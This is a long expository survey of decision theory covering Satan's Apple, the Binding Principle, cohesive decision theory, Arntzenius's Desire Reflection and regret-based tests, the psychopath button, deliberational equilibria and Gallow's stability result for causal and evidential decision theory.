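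If Eve had to choose all her pieces at once, the argument for taking every piece would be a fallacy. Arntzenius and colleagues compare her to someone choosing an outfit for a party. Suppose his green trousers look better than his other trousers whatever else he wears. If he has finitely many outfits, at least one is best, and any best outfit includes the green trousers. With infinitely many outfits there may be no best one, so it doesn't follow that he should wear the green trousers. Eve has no best selection either, because she could improve any finite selection by adding a piece. She should just take a very large finite number of pieces.

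When the offers come one at a time, she can commit to taking the first million pieces and no more, if she is able to bind herself. If she can't bind herself, but believes that taking the first piece would cause her to take all the rest and that refusing it would cause her to refuse them all, she should refuse it. If she can't bind herself and her choices don't influence each other, Arntzenius and colleagues accept that rationality requires her to take every piece and lose the Garden. Merely planning to stop after a million wouldn't help, because the next piece would still be worth taking when Satan offered it.

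They make this easier to accept by replacing Eve with infinitely many advisors, each in a separate cubicle and deciding about one piece for her. Advisor 37 wants what is best for Eve and cannot affect what the others do, so he should tell her to take piece 37. Every other advisor should reason the same way. If Advisor 37 thinks the others are like him, his refusing would be evidence that they will refuse too, which would be good for Eve. But the three philosophers are causal decision theorists and do not count this as a reason to refuse.

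Arntzenius and colleagues deny that Eve's choices are irrational as a series even though each is rational by itself, because people make individual decisions at particular times, and a rule about whole series would give them no motive to decide any differently. But they do blame people who neglect an available means of commitment. Fred must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions, and he wins a large prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is always indifferent, and he says "0" every time. He was irrational not to form an intention at the start if he could have made success more likely by doing so, but otherwise he did nothing wrong.

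Eve's means of commitment would have to be extraordinarily reliable. Jamie Dreier pointed out that if she still had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, she would take infinitely many pieces over infinitely many offers with probability 1.

Binding themselves in advance was already well known to help people who expect their desires to change, such as Ulysses, who knew what the Sirens would do to him. But Eve's desires stay the same, and she is rational throughout. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that people like her are "punished, not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

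Eve's losses are harder to excuse than a two-boxer's. Rachel could say that she never had Irene's options, because the predictor had left her box empty, but Satan would offer anybody the same pieces, and Eve loses the Garden only because of what she does. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* compares her position to that of someone with circular preferences, who can be led through a series of trades that each look good to her but together leave her worse off. Circular preferences are a standard example of irrationality, but Eve's preferences have no obvious defect.

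### The Binding Principle and self-recommendation

Meacham generalises this defence into the Binding Principle: a counterintuitive result of a decision theory does not count against the theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Arntzenius and colleagues had not stated the principle explicitly, but they confirmed to him that they held it.

Elga noted that the principle needs a restriction. Under one possible rule, people should maximise expected utility if they can bind themselves and minimise it if they can't. The rule's advice is terrible only for people who can't bind themselves, but nobody would excuse it for that reason. Meacham suggests limiting the principle to rules whose advice depends only on the agent's current beliefs, current desires and available acts.

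He also explains that the principle needs a kind of binding that gives the agent extra options, so that at any point she can pick a policy and go straight to the outcome it would have led to. This differs from willpower, which is the ability to carry out whatever she has planned. Willpower alone would be no use to an agent who always follows CDT or EDT, because she would stop following the theory if she carried out a plan that it forbids.

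The principle affects the answer to Skyrms's question, which Meacham makes precise. He defines a perspective as an agent's beliefs and desires at some time. A theory is self-recommending from a perspective if, from that perspective, it ranks the policies that describe how its followers might behave among the best.

A good theory can fail this test for reasons that do not discredit it, so he considers only agents who believe three things about their own future:

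- **They will update by conditionalisation.** When they learn something, they will adopt the probabilities that they previously had conditional on it. Someone who knows that a coin landed heads, but expects to forget this before she can bet, would prefer to be a person who always bets on heads. She has doubts about her memory, and they give her no reason to doubt her decision theory.
- **Their desires will stay the same.** Someone who wants everybody to be happy, but expects to care only about money one day, would prefer to be a person who goes on promoting happiness.
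- **They have a negligible chance of deviating from the theory.** An alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of her local bar would do best to go there and not drink. She should stay at home if she expects to give in.

Even with these restrictions, EDT fails when both boxes are transparent. Before the prediction, it assigns a value of $11,000 to its followers' behaviour and $990,000 to a rule of taking one box whatever one sees. CDT fails in Satan's Apple because its followers get −9, while people who take exactly the first hundred pieces get nearly 1.

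Agents who can bind themselves avoid both results. The EDT agent commits herself to taking one box before she looks, and Eve commits herself to stopping somewhere. If the Binding Principle is true, only agents like these matter for judging the theories, and Meacham finds both theories self-recommending for them. *On choosing how to choose* (Pettigrew 2023) uses self-recommendation to argue against many alternatives to expected utility theory, so an excuse for failing the test could help defend those alternatives as well as CDT and EDT.

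### Who gains from the excuse

Causal decision theorists have tried to blunt the taunt "why ain'cha rich?" by finding games in which EDT agents are foreseeably poor. The transparent boxes provide one. Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory*, adds a game in which CDT agents also do well. The Yankees are playing a series of baseball games against the Red Sox and have a 90% chance of winning each one. Before each game, the agent must bet on one team. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Just before she bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win her bet:

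| | Told that she will win | Told that she will lose |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | +$2 | −$1 |

An EDT agent always bets on the Red Sox, because that bet looks better by a dollar whatever the predictor tells her. Over ten games she expects to win $2 once and lose $1 nine times, for a net loss of $7. A CDT agent treats the winner as fixed, since her bet can't affect it. She values a bet on the Yankees at 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 and a bet on the Red Sox at −$0.70, so she always bets on the Yankees and expects to gain $7 over ten games.

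This profit depends on Arntzenius's assumption, made in a footnote, that the CDT agent has no beliefs about which bet she will make. If she were sure she was about to back the Yankees, and then heard that she would lose, she would conclude that the Red Sox were going to win and would want to back them instead.

Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, object that the example is subtly incoherent and that it averages the returns over the wrong set of bets. In a review of Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Schwarz reports a related reply, that we should ask what the agent can foresee from her evidence when she bets. Once she knows that she will win, she can foresee $2 from betting on the Red Sox and only $1 from betting on the Yankees. Schwarz answers that this standard already assumes EDT. He would compare only people who face the same facts outside their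 control. That standard favours CDT, and he admits that he can't justify it without begging the question either.

Meacham argues that in the bets, an EDT agent who can bind herself will commit to the Yankees before the predictor speaks and will expect to win $7, as the CDT agent does. She can also bind herself in time when the boxes are transparent. By the Binding Principle, then, neither game counts against EDT, but Newcomb's problem still counts against CDT, because binding can't help a CDT agent if the prediction was made before she was born. Three causal decision theorists had thus defended CDT with a principle that favors EDT in the argument about wealth.

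A causal decision theorist might look for a similar game that EDT agents lose even if they can bind themselves. Suppose an agent starts life knowing what is in both boxes. She never sees a reason to bind herself to one-boxing, so she takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Meacham replies that the taunt works only against people who could expect beforehand to be richer if they chose differently, and this agent never expects that. But a CDT agent whose choice was predicted before her birth could say much the same, since by her causal calculation one-boxing would never have made her richer. The two agents differ only if expectations are calculated evidentially, which is what the two sides disagree about.

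CDT would gain from the principle in another kind of case. In a story used by Gibbard and Harper, a man must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo. Death, an excellent predictor, has already written one of the cities in an appointment book, and the man will die if he goes to that city. Whenever he leans towards one city, he comes to think that Death will be there, so CDT favours the other. In 1986 Reed Richter extended the story by starting the man halfway between the cities, an hour's walk from each, with five hours left before jackals come out and eat anyone still in the desert. As the man walks towards Aleppo, he grows more confident that Death is there and turns back, and the same thing happens on the way to Damascus. He wanders for four hours, thirsty and tired, before he has to head for the nearer city. He could have foreseen this, and if he had been able to bind himself, he would have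 picked a city and walked straight there.

### The case against the principle

Meacham thinks we should reject the Binding Principle even though it would help both theories. If we complain that CDT leads Eve to disaster, the principle's defender replies that she would be fine if she could bind herself. That is true, but it describes a different situation and doesn't make CDT's advice any better in the one she is in.

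Meacham compares binding with randomising. If the man in the story chose between Damascus and Aleppo by tossing a coin that Death couldn't predict, the man's chance of survival would rise from almost nothing to 50%. Some philosophers have defended CDT by saying that its trouble with such cases goes away once agents can randomise. Meacham objects that this changes the case, because a man with an unpredictable coin has more options than the man in the original story and faces a much weaker predictor. Being able to randomise is useful, but so is omniscience, and we shouldn't ignore a theory's bad advice to people who can't randomise any more than we ignore its bad advice to people who aren't omniscient.

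Arntzenius had himself made a similar complaint about randomising devices. He wrote that we hardly ever have one, and that if we did, we would be facing a different decision. It is hard to see why this should count against appealing to randomising devices but not against appealing to the ability to bind oneself.

Schwarz accepts the comparison but draws the opposite conclusion. He has argued that ideally rational agents must be able to randomise, and he has some sympathy for the idea that they must also be able to bind themselves. This goes further than Arntzenius and colleagues, who deny that lacking the ability to bind oneself is a deficiency in rationality. Requiring these abilities might save CDT as a theory of ideal agents. But people who have neither ability would still need to know what to do, and following CDT would still lead them to disaster in Satan's Apple.

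The principle also seems to excuse too much. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) describes a prisoner, John, whose captors have tossed a fair coin to decide whether to free him or torture him. In each of two rounds he sees a coloured light, which has a 90% chance of being red if they will torture him and a 10% chance if they won't. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make the light red in any later round, whatever the coin showed. The captors erase his memory after each decision, and he is certain that he will always decide the same way on seeing red.

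If John's policy is not to pay, a red light makes him 90% confident that he faces torture. If he pays, he has to allow that this may be the second round and that he may have rigged the light himself, so red is weaker evidence of torture and his confidence falls. Under EDT, he should therefore pay, although paying only spoils his evidence. Isaacs and Levinstein think he obviously shouldn't, though they acknowledge that some views about memory loss would change the probabilities.

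Suppose John can bind himself before he sees the first light. At that point his chance of torture is 50% whether or not he adopts a policy of paying, and paying costs money, so under EDT he should bind himself never to pay. The bad advice therefore arises only for agents who can't bind themselves, so the Binding Principle would excuse it. This is a reason to distrust the principle, since lacking a way to bind himself hardly makes it sensible for John to buy misleading evidence.

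Meacham accepts the weaker principle that it would be unfair to blame a decision rule for a bad result if no rule could avoid that result without the agent binding herself. This doesn't help CDT or EDT, because other rules avoid disaster in Satan's Apple. If Eve has planned to stop after a hundred pieces, McClennen's resolute choice requires her to stop, and Meacham thinks the theories of Gauthier and Bratman do too. A causal decision theorist will reply that these rules succeed only by telling her to refuse a piece that would only benefit her. But this reply defends each of her choices separately and no longer relies on her inability to bind herself.

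### Doing what one would have bound oneself to do

Meacham also constructs a rule that requires neither binding nor an earlier plan. He calls it cohesive decision theory, and it tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do at the start if she had been able to. The cohesive expected utility of a policy s is

CoEU(s) = Σ_w ic(w : s) · iu(w)

where w runs over all the ways the world might be, iu(w) is how much she initially valued w, and ic(w : s) is the probability that she initially gave to w on the supposition that she follows s. The supposition can be evidential or causal, so the theory has two versions. She finds a policy with the highest value and does whatever it assigns to her present situation.

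With transparent boxes, the evidential version selects the policy that was best before the prediction, so an agent who sees the million leaves the $1,000 behind, even if she has never heard of the game and has made no resolution about it. Burgess would say that the same agent has reached the second stage and should take both boxes.

In Satan's Apple the rule is less decisive. No finite number of pieces is best, so Meacham lets an agent follow any policy that comes close enough to the upper limit. The theory permits Eve to stop after a hundred pieces but doesn't require it. After a hundred, she could switch to a policy of stopping at two hundred, then to one of stopping at three hundred, and never break the rule. McClennen's resolute chooser is safer here, because her plan fixes which piece is her last.

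The theory also has to specify which beliefs are the initial ones. Taking them to be the first beliefs the agent ever had would be arbitrary. Meacham prefers the beliefs the agent ought to have if she had no evidence. This gives "the best policy beforehand" a definite starting point, though philosophers disagree about whether only one set of such beliefs is reasonable.

One could object that he has compared CDT and EDT with a rule of a different kind, since their advice depends only on what the agent believes and wants now. He therefore offers a second formula:

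CoEU₂(s) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) · Σ_w icᵢ(w : s) · u(w)

Here u(w) is how much she values w now, each icᵢ is a set of initial beliefs that she might have had, and cr(icᵢ) is the probability she now assigns to having had them. The formula uses only her present attitudes, including her opinion about what her initial beliefs were. It still keeps unbound agents from being driven to disaster in cases like Eve's.

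Several people objected to Meacham that an agent should act on her current beliefs, and that consulting beliefs she has outgrown makes no sense. He answers that the theory takes account of what she has learned, because a policy assigns acts to situations and her current beliefs are part of her situation. An agent who sees an empty box will therefore act differently from one who sees a full box. The theory uses an agent's initial beliefs only to rank policies.

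He then asks what it means for an act to be reasonable by her current beliefs. If it means that the act maximises expected utility on those beliefs, the objection assumes the kind of theory he is questioning. If it means that cohesive decision theory prescribes the act, she is already doing what is reasonable. And if the critic just wants to know why anyone should accept the theory, the answer is that we should accept it to the extent that it prescribes the right acts in particular cases.

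This is a fair answer to the charge of incoherence, but some of the theory's advice is hard to accept. Meacham concedes that it tells the alcoholic to go to the bar, because it ranks policies by how well things would go if she followed them and ignores how likely she is to give in. He could reasonably set her case aside when testing whether theories recommend themselves, but not when the question is where she should spend the evening.

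The theory also has an odd consequence when an agent might face either Newcomb's problem or Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon rewards people who would have taken both boxes in the original problem. Suppose both predictors are perfect, and the agent initially gave probability p to facing Newcomb's problem and q to facing the Revenge. The policy of one-boxing in Newcomb's problem is worth p × $1,000,000 + q × $1,000, and the policy of two-boxing is worth p × $1,000 + q × $1,001,000, so one-boxing is better only if q is less than 0.999p. According to the theory, then, what she should do in Newcomb's problem depends on how likely she once thought she was to face the Revenge, even though she now knows she isn't facing it.

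## When an agent can expect not to regret an act, 2007 to 2012

Meacham's cohesive rule judges an act by the beliefs the agent started with. We can also judge it by how she will see it once she knows more. Arntzenius (2008) took a maxim from Edith Piaf's song "Non, je ne regrette rien": if people decide rationally, they should never be in a position to predict that they will regret what they decide. Bratman had asked whether people will be glad, at the end of a plan, that they stuck to it. Arntzenius uses regret to test decision theories, and he argues that EDT and CDT both fail, though in different cases.

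### From belief to desire

His formal version copies a principle about belief from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Under Belief Reflection, a person's present probability for a claim should equal the average of the probabilities she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she is sure that she will be 80% confident of something tomorrow, she should be 80% confident of it today. Desire Reflection is the same requirement for desirability, which is how much she wants something all things considered:

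Des₁(X) = E₁(Des₂(X))

Here Des₁(X) and Des₂(X) are how desirable X is to her now and later, and E₁ is her present expectation. She can meet the requirement even if she likes bananas today and knows that she will like oranges better tomorrow. But she violates it if she wants a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning she will want an orange for that lunch.

Arntzenius supports this with the example of a customer who gets orange juice every morning from a stand outside her door. Today she would pay 10 cents to get coffee instead the day after tomorrow, and she knows that tomorrow she would pay 10 cents to change the order back. If she pays both times, she gets the juice she would have had anyway and is 20 cents poorer. He admits that she could foresee this and refuse to pay, but he finds such foreseeable switches in preference as worrying as circular preferences.

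His case against EDT relies only on Weak Desire Reflection, the requirement that merely learning evidence should not shift how desirable you expect an act to be. He defends it by imagining a friend who shares your initial beliefs and your values but has since learned more. The friend isn't allowed to tell you what she knows, but she can advise you, and surely you should take her advice. If your later self differs from you only in knowing more, that self is in the same position as the friend, so you should trust its view of your options too.

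### What Mary will see in the box

Arntzenius tests EDT on a version of Newcomb's problem with small payoffs. Mary can take an opaque box alone or with a second box that holds $1. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has put $10 in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that one, and nothing otherwise. She types her choice into a computer, and the game-master carries it out an hour later. During that hour, she sees what is in the boxes. She doesn't completely trust her memory of what she typed, so she can still evaluate having typed either answer.

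| | Before she looks | If she sees $10 | If she sees nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Both boxes | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2 | 11 | 1 |

By EDT's standard, Mary should take one box. But she knows as she types that she will wish she had taken both, whatever she sees. One-boxing is better by $7 before she looks, but two-boxing is certain to be better by $1 afterwards. Arntzenius allows desirabilities at different times to have different scales, but this doesn't help her because changing the scale can't reverse an order of preference.

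Arntzenius defends calculating the expected utility of a past act against the possible objection that this makes no sense. He answers that Mary still has beliefs and values, so the formula still gives a number, and anyone who dislikes calling that number the value of an act may call it the value of news about the act. His argument also doesn't depend on Mary's poor memory. She might instead share a bank account with Rosie, not know which boxes Rosie took, and then see what was in the boxes.

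EDT fails the test because its values depend on probabilities conditional on an act. Write V(a, I) for the value that an act a would have for Mary after she has learned I. Her present value for the act and her expectation of its later value are then

V₁(a) = Σ_I P(I | a) · V(a, I)

E₁(V₂(a)) = Σ_I P(I) · V(a, I)

The two sums differ only in their weights. When Mary calculates the present value of each act, she gives a full box a probability of 90% if she one-boxes and 10% if she two-boxes. When she forecasts how she will feel after looking, she uses the same probability of a full box for both acts. The sums always agree if what she will learn is independent of what she does, but the contents of the box are not independent of her choice.

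### Why CDT passes the test

A CDT agent does not have this problem. Call each K, the part of the world she holds fixed, a causal situation, and let U_K(a) be the value of act a in that situation. Arntzenius's proof then has four steps:

1. Her present value for an act is U(a) = Σ_K P(K) · U_K(a).
2. If K and the act together settle the outcome, nothing she learns can change U_K(a). Learning I changes only the probabilities of the situations, so the act's new value is Σ_K P(K | I) · U_K(a).
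3. Averaged over everything she might learn, the later value is Σ_I P(I) · Σ_K P(K | I) · U_K(a), which is the same as Σ_K [Σ_I P(I) · P(K | I)] · U_K(a).
4. By Belief Reflection, the sum in square brackets is P(K). The average later value is therefore U(a), the value she started with.

Suppose Mary follows CDT and gives probability p to the box being full. One-boxing is worth 10p to her and two-boxing 10p + 1. If she sees a full box, the values become 10 and 11, and if she sees an empty one, they become 0 and 1. Averaging these values with weights p and 1 − p gives 10p and 10p + 1 again. She prefers two-boxing before she looks and will still prefer it afterwards, whichever box she sees.

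Step 2 needs causal situations detailed enough to settle what each act leads to. If the world is partly chancy, there may be no description of it before the act that is this detailed. For that case, Arntzenius lets K and the act settle only the *chances* of the outcomes, and assumes that the agent knows these chances and sets her probabilities by them. The proof then works only for information about the world before she acts, because the act cannot affect the earlier world and learning about it leaves the chances unchanged. It doesn't cover learning afterwards how a coin landed, which replaces a chance of one half with certainty.

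The proof doesn't depend on the situations being *causal*. It works for any division of the possibilities that settles what each act leads to, as long as the agent weights the parts by their plain probabilities. In the bets on the Yankees and the Red Sox, a person could divide the possibilities into "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet". She would pass the test and still back the Red Sox every time, losing money as the EDT agent does. Arntzenius therefore adds that people should normally choose a division that they don't expect to be correlated with their acts. He makes an exception for the contents of Newcomb's box, which are correlated with the agent's act. A one-boxer can reasonably ask why there should be an exception in exactly the case where one-boxers and two-boxers disagree.

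### A sensible purchase that she is certain to regret

Schwarz found an ordinary case with the same structure as Mary's. In *Desire Reflection* (2008), he imagines that Mary can buy a lottery ticket for $1. If she buys it, she has a 50% chance of winning $1,000. If she doesn't, an administrative error gives her a chance of 0.0001 of winning anyway. Buying is worth $499 to her and not buying is worth 10 cents, so she buys. Later she forgets whether she bought a ticket, and then learns whether she won:

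| | She learns that she won | She learns that she lost |
|---|---|---|
| Having bought a ticket | $999 | −$1 |
| Not having bought one | $1,000 | $0 |

Either way, she will hope that she didn't buy the ticket, and she could have known this from the start. But nobody would say she should have kept her dollar. Schwarz concludes that an act can be perfectly rational even if the agent is certain she will later hope she didn't do it.

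The result of the lottery is an effect of buying the ticket, unlike the contents of Newcomb's box, which taking the box does not affect. Arntzenius's proof for a chancy world excludes information like the lottery result, and the lottery shows why it has to. If a CDT agent's causal situations settle only the chances of winning, then learning the result will make her wish she hadn't bought the ticket, just as it does for an EDT agent. She avoids this regret if her situations also settle whether a ticket of hers *would* win. When she hears that she has won, and thinks she probably bought a ticket, she will then conclude that she almost certainly won because of it.

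Arntzenius could therefore restrict Weak Desire Reflection to information about matters that the act does not affect. The lottery would then be no counterexample, and EDT would still fail when Mary looks in the box. But a defender of EDT could instead restrict the principle to information that is not *correlated* with the act. EDT would then always pass, since the two sums above would be equal. The lottery gives no reason to prefer either restriction, because winning is both an effect of buying a ticket and correlated with it. To choose between them, we need to know whether a correlation without causation should matter to a decision, which is the question that divides one-boxers and two-boxers.

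Schwarz also points out that EDT satisfies a reflection principle closer to van Fraassen's original. Suppose that Mary will later value not having bought a ticket at some amount x. Then, *given that supposition*, she should value not buying at x now, and she does. She will value it at $1,000 only if she wins, so not buying under that supposition means winning the prize without paying for a ticket, which is worth $1,000 to her. The principle doesn't require her to average the two cases with the wrong weights.

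Schwarz doesn't think that this rescues one-boxing. In *Preference Reflection* (2021), he defends the argument from the better-informed friend, provided that we read it as an argument about which act is more worth choosing rather than which would be better news. He argues that if you would prefer one act to another given any possible answer to some question, you should prefer it without knowing the answer. A friend who has looked in the opaque box would advise you to take both boxes whatever she saw, so you should take both even without knowing what she saw.

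Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, has a counterexample to the idea that it is always right to do what a better-informed adviser would recommend. Before tomorrow's battle you can spend your money on a suit of armour or on drink. Armour would greatly improve your chance of survival, so you should buy it. But suppose a time-traveller tells you whether you will survive. If you are going to die, the armour will be wasted, and if you are going to live, you don't need it. Ahmed argues that either way you should now buy the drink.

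Schwarz doesn't find this convincing. Suppose you learn that you will die. If you decide against the armour, you should expect to die from a blow that it might well have stopped, so going without it looks like a mistake. If you decide to buy it, you should expect to die wearing it, so you might as well have had the drink. He suspects that people's intuitions about the case will divide as they do about Newcomb's problem. He also says it would be good to have a proof that CDT satisfies his principle, and that he can't find the one he vaguely remembers.

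### The psychopath button

The soldier who knows he will die keeps finding reasons against whatever he is about to do. Andy Egan published several cases like this in 2007 as counterexamples to CDT, and Arntzenius adapted one of them. Johnny has a button that will kill all psychopaths. He would like them dead, but he cares much more about staying alive. Pushing the button is worth 10 to him if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, and doing nothing is worth 0. He thinks there is a 1% chance that he is a psychopath, but a 90% chance if he pushes the button and no chance if he doesn't.

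Pushing the button won't turn him into a psychopath, so CDT treats the question as settled independently of his act. Before he decides, pushing is worth

0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9

and he decides to push. But once he is sure that he will, he has to raise his probability of being a psychopath to 90%, and pushing is now worth

0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89

Arntzenius mistakenly gives this figure as −80, but the error doesn't affect his argument. Johnny regrets his decision to push before he has moved his finger. If he decides to leave the button alone, he becomes certain that he is not a psychopath. Pushing is then worth 10, so he regrets that decision too. Philosophers call this decision instability. Newcomb's problem doesn't cause it, because a CDT agent who becomes sure that she will take both boxes concludes that the opaque one is probably empty and still prefers to take both.

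Johnny violates Piaf's maxim although he satisfies Weak Desire Reflection. For his probabilities to be consistent, he has to start with a 1/90 probability of pushing, since 90% of 1/90 is 1%. He therefore expects to learn with probability 1/90 that he will push, which would make pushing worth −89, and with probability 89/90 that he won't, which would make it worth 10. The average is (−89 + 890)/90 = 8.9, the same as the value of pushing before he learns anything, but he will push only in the case where it is worth −89. The proof that CDT passes the test therefore does not guarantee that a CDT agent will be content with her decision.

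An EDT agent in Johnny's place values pushing at −89 from the start, so she leaves the button alone. Arntzenius thinks that she can usually be content with this, but only if deciding teaches her nothing except what she will do, and the probability that she is a psychopath if she pushes still makes sense when she is certain that she won't. If deliberation can change her probabilities in other ways, she too may regret a decision as soon as she has made it.

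### Settling into indecision

Arntzenius's remedy, which he credits mostly to Brian Skyrms, is for Johnny to change his mind by degrees. Pushing looks good at first, so he becomes a little more confident that he will push. This makes him more confident that he is a psychopath, so pushing looks slightly less good, and he recalculates. He stops when neither act looks better than the other. If q is his probability of being a psychopath, that happens when

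−100q + 10(1 − q) = 0

so q = 1/11. He is a psychopath only if he pushes, and then with a probability of 90%, so his probability of pushing must be (1/11) ÷ 0.9 = 10/99, or about 10%. Arntzenius himself gives 1/11 for pushing and 9/110 for being a psychopath. At those figures pushing would still be worth 1, and Johnny would not yet be at rest.

A resting point like this, which Arntzenius calls an equilibrium, exists whenever the agent has finitely many acts and situations to consider and adjusts her probabilities by a continuous rule. This follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which a continuous map from a suitable space to itself leaves at least one point where it was. If an agent has several equilibria, Arntzenius says she should be in the one with the highest value. He calls this view deliberational decision theory. It determines how confident Johnny should be that he will push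 the button, but not whether he should push it, and Arntzenius admits that this is odd.

Assuming continuity rules out some cases. Schwarz returns to the man who must choose between Damascus and Aleppo, but supposes that Death predicts correctly only 60% of the time and that Death's sister will kill the man at once if he is unsure where he will go. Each city still looks worse than the other once he settles on it, and he now has reason not to stay undecided either. Arntzenius excludes such cases on the ground that the laws of nature are probably continuous, so no physical being could react so abruptly to a tiny doubt. Schwarz takes them more seriously but isn't sure what to say about them. Perhaps everything the man could do is irrational, or perhaps decision theory has no advice for him.

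Ahmed objects to the remedy itself. He compares the original button, A, with a button B that does the same thing for a small fee, but which psychopaths are no more likely to push than anyone else. Pushing B is better than doing nothing, and pushing A is better than pushing B because it saves the fee. Ahmed argues that a causal decision theorist must therefore agree that pushing A is better than doing nothing, and should not be undecided about it.

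Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents* (2021), replies that the value of pushing A depends on what else the agent can do, because this affects what she should expect of herself. In his version, pushing A is worth −90 to a psychopath and 10 to anyone else, and only a psychopath would push it. If she has to push one of the two buttons, she will push A, conclude that she is a psychopath and expect −90. If she may also do nothing, she will settle at a 10% inclination to push A, at which point pushing it is worth 0. Each of Ahmed's comparisons is correct given the beliefs she would have in one situation, but she never has both sets of beliefs at once.

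Ahmed also asks how anyone could be 90% confident of leaving the button alone while indifferent between the two acts. Schwarz answers that someone choosing between two equally good piles of hay can pick one and be confident of taking it without coming to prefer it. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that in many of these cases the remedy depends on an incorrect way of calculating expected utilities.

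Even if the calculation is sound, the remedy doesn't prevent Johnny from regretting what he does. He has no regrets while he is undecided, but he eventually has to act. When he notices what he has done, his probability that he is a psychopath jumps to 90% if he pushed the button or falls to zero if he didn't, and the other act then looks better.

### Whether foreseen regret makes a choice irrational

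James Joyce, who had defended Rachel's refusal to envy Irene's choice, thought the maxim was too demanding. In a talk, Joyce (2009) distinguished two versions. Under the strong version, you can't rationally choose an act if you know you will regret choosing it. Under the weak version, this holds only if you have an alternative you would not regret choosing. Johnny would regret either act, so only the strong version rules them out.

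Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, argues that a choice can be rational even if the agent foresees regretting it. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, explains that, on Joyce's view, an agent must get any free, relevant information before she decides, and that this includes information about her own leanings. She should therefore keep deliberating until she reaches equilibrium, when her remaining options look equally good and she may pick any of them. She will have grounds to regret her choice afterwards, but she would also have had grounds to regret any other act she might have picked.

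Joyce seems to have the better argument on this point. When Johnny reaches equilibrium, he has used everything he could find out about himself by thinking. He regrets his act only because he then learns which act it is. If he learns this while he can still change his mind, he hasn't finished deliberating, and if he learns it later, he couldn't have used it. Arntzenius would answer that Johnny's decision is his settled state of mind, which he does not regret. But Johnny wants to know whether to press the button, and Joyce at least tells him that he may press it or not.

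Armendt agrees with Joyce about regret but drops the requirement that deliberation reach equilibrium. He holds that CDT endorses, at each moment, whatever is best by the agent's beliefs at that moment. Egan had argued that CDT endorses acts which the agent confidently expects to turn out worse. Armendt replies that Egan takes advice based on the agent's early beliefs and applies it to a decision she makes after those beliefs have changed. He adds that deliberation takes time, so it can be rational to stop early, and his practical advice to people who recognise a problem of this kind is to "just pick".

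In a case from Gallow's *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, an agent regrets her choice because she stops deliberating too early. She has three doors to choose from. Door X costs her $100 and door P pays her $100. Door Q pays $101 if a perfect predictor expected her to choose X, and nothing otherwise. Suppose she is more than 99.1% sure that she will choose X. Then Q is worth more to her than P, so CDT recommends Q. As soon as she chooses Q, she knows nothing is behind it. Unlike Johnny, she had an option she would not have regretted, so she violates even Joyce's weak principle. If she had kept deliberating, as Joyce requires, she would have become less confident of choosing X and ended up with P.

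Other causal decision theorists have tried to avoid the problem differently. Bales (2018), in *Intentions and instability*, argues that Egan's objection fails if decision theory evaluates intentions rather than acts, although Schwarz has argued against treating an agent's options as intentions. Williamson (2021), in *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths*, holds that there are good reasons to follow unmodified CDT even in the psychopath button case.

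### The price of stable advice

Gallow sides with the critics who find the changing advice troubling. He thinks that if a theory permits an act, it should still permit it when the agent acts on that permission. He calls a theory stable if it can rank her options using only what each act would bring about in each state of the world and how probable each state is given each act. The ranking then can't change as she changes her mind about what she will do. EDT is stable in this sense and CDT is not. Gallow proves that no plausible stable theory satisfies a causal version of statistician Leonard Savage's Sure Thing Principle.

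The principle looks harmless. If your choice has no effect on whether E is true, and two acts are equally rational on the supposition that E is false, you may compare them by supposing that E is true. For example, suppose somebody offers you a bet that the world will end tonight. No money will change hands if it does, so you can decide whether to bet by supposing that it won't.

Two doors and $100 are enough to show how the proof works. With a probability of 20%, a random device puts the money behind the left door. Otherwise a perfect predictor puts it behind whichever door the agent is *not* going to open. If the device places the money, she should obviously open the left door. If the predictor places it, the doors are exactly alike from her point of view, so a stable theory has to rank them equally. By the Sure Thing Principle, then, the left door is the better choice overall. The expected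 amounts behind the doors are:

| | If she is going to open the left door | If she is going to open the right door |
|---|---|---|
| Left door | $20 | $100 |
| Right door | $80 | $0 |

Now suppose that, only if she is going to open the left door, there is also a chance that she will receive a fixed sum whichever door she opens. By the Sure Thing Principle she should ignore this chance, although it changes both amounts in the left-hand column. Gallow uses this to show that anyone who accepts the principle may add the same number to both amounts in a column, or multiply both by the same positive number, without affecting which door is better. So she may subtract $20 from each amount in the left-hand column, leaving $0 and $60, and multiply by 5/3 to get $0 and $100. The doors are now exactly alike again, so a stable theory has to rank them equally, even though the same principle already implied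 that the left door is better.

The proof also needs two assumptions that are hard to deny. The first is that an option is irrational if it is certain to pay less than some amount and every alternative is certain to pay more. The second is that risk-neutral people treat an expected $50 like a certain $50. Gallow also proves a weaker version of the principle, which applies only when both acts would lead to exactly the same outcome if E were false. For that proof, he assumes that an agent may rule out an obviously hopeless option before comparing the rest.

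Arntzenius's theory is stable, so he has to give up the Sure Thing Principle. At equilibrium the agent is 62.5% confident that she will open the left door, and each door is worth $50 to her. She has no reason to prefer the left door, even though the random device can only favour it. Joyce and Skyrms let their advice depend on where deliberation starts, so their theories are not stable in Gallow's sense, but he notes that they violate the principle too. This is uncomfortable for causal decision theorists, who often defend two-boxing by reasoning separately about a full box and an empty one. It doesn't threaten two-boxing itself, because taking both boxes is better by $1,000 at every probability, which makes two-boxing the only equilibrium.

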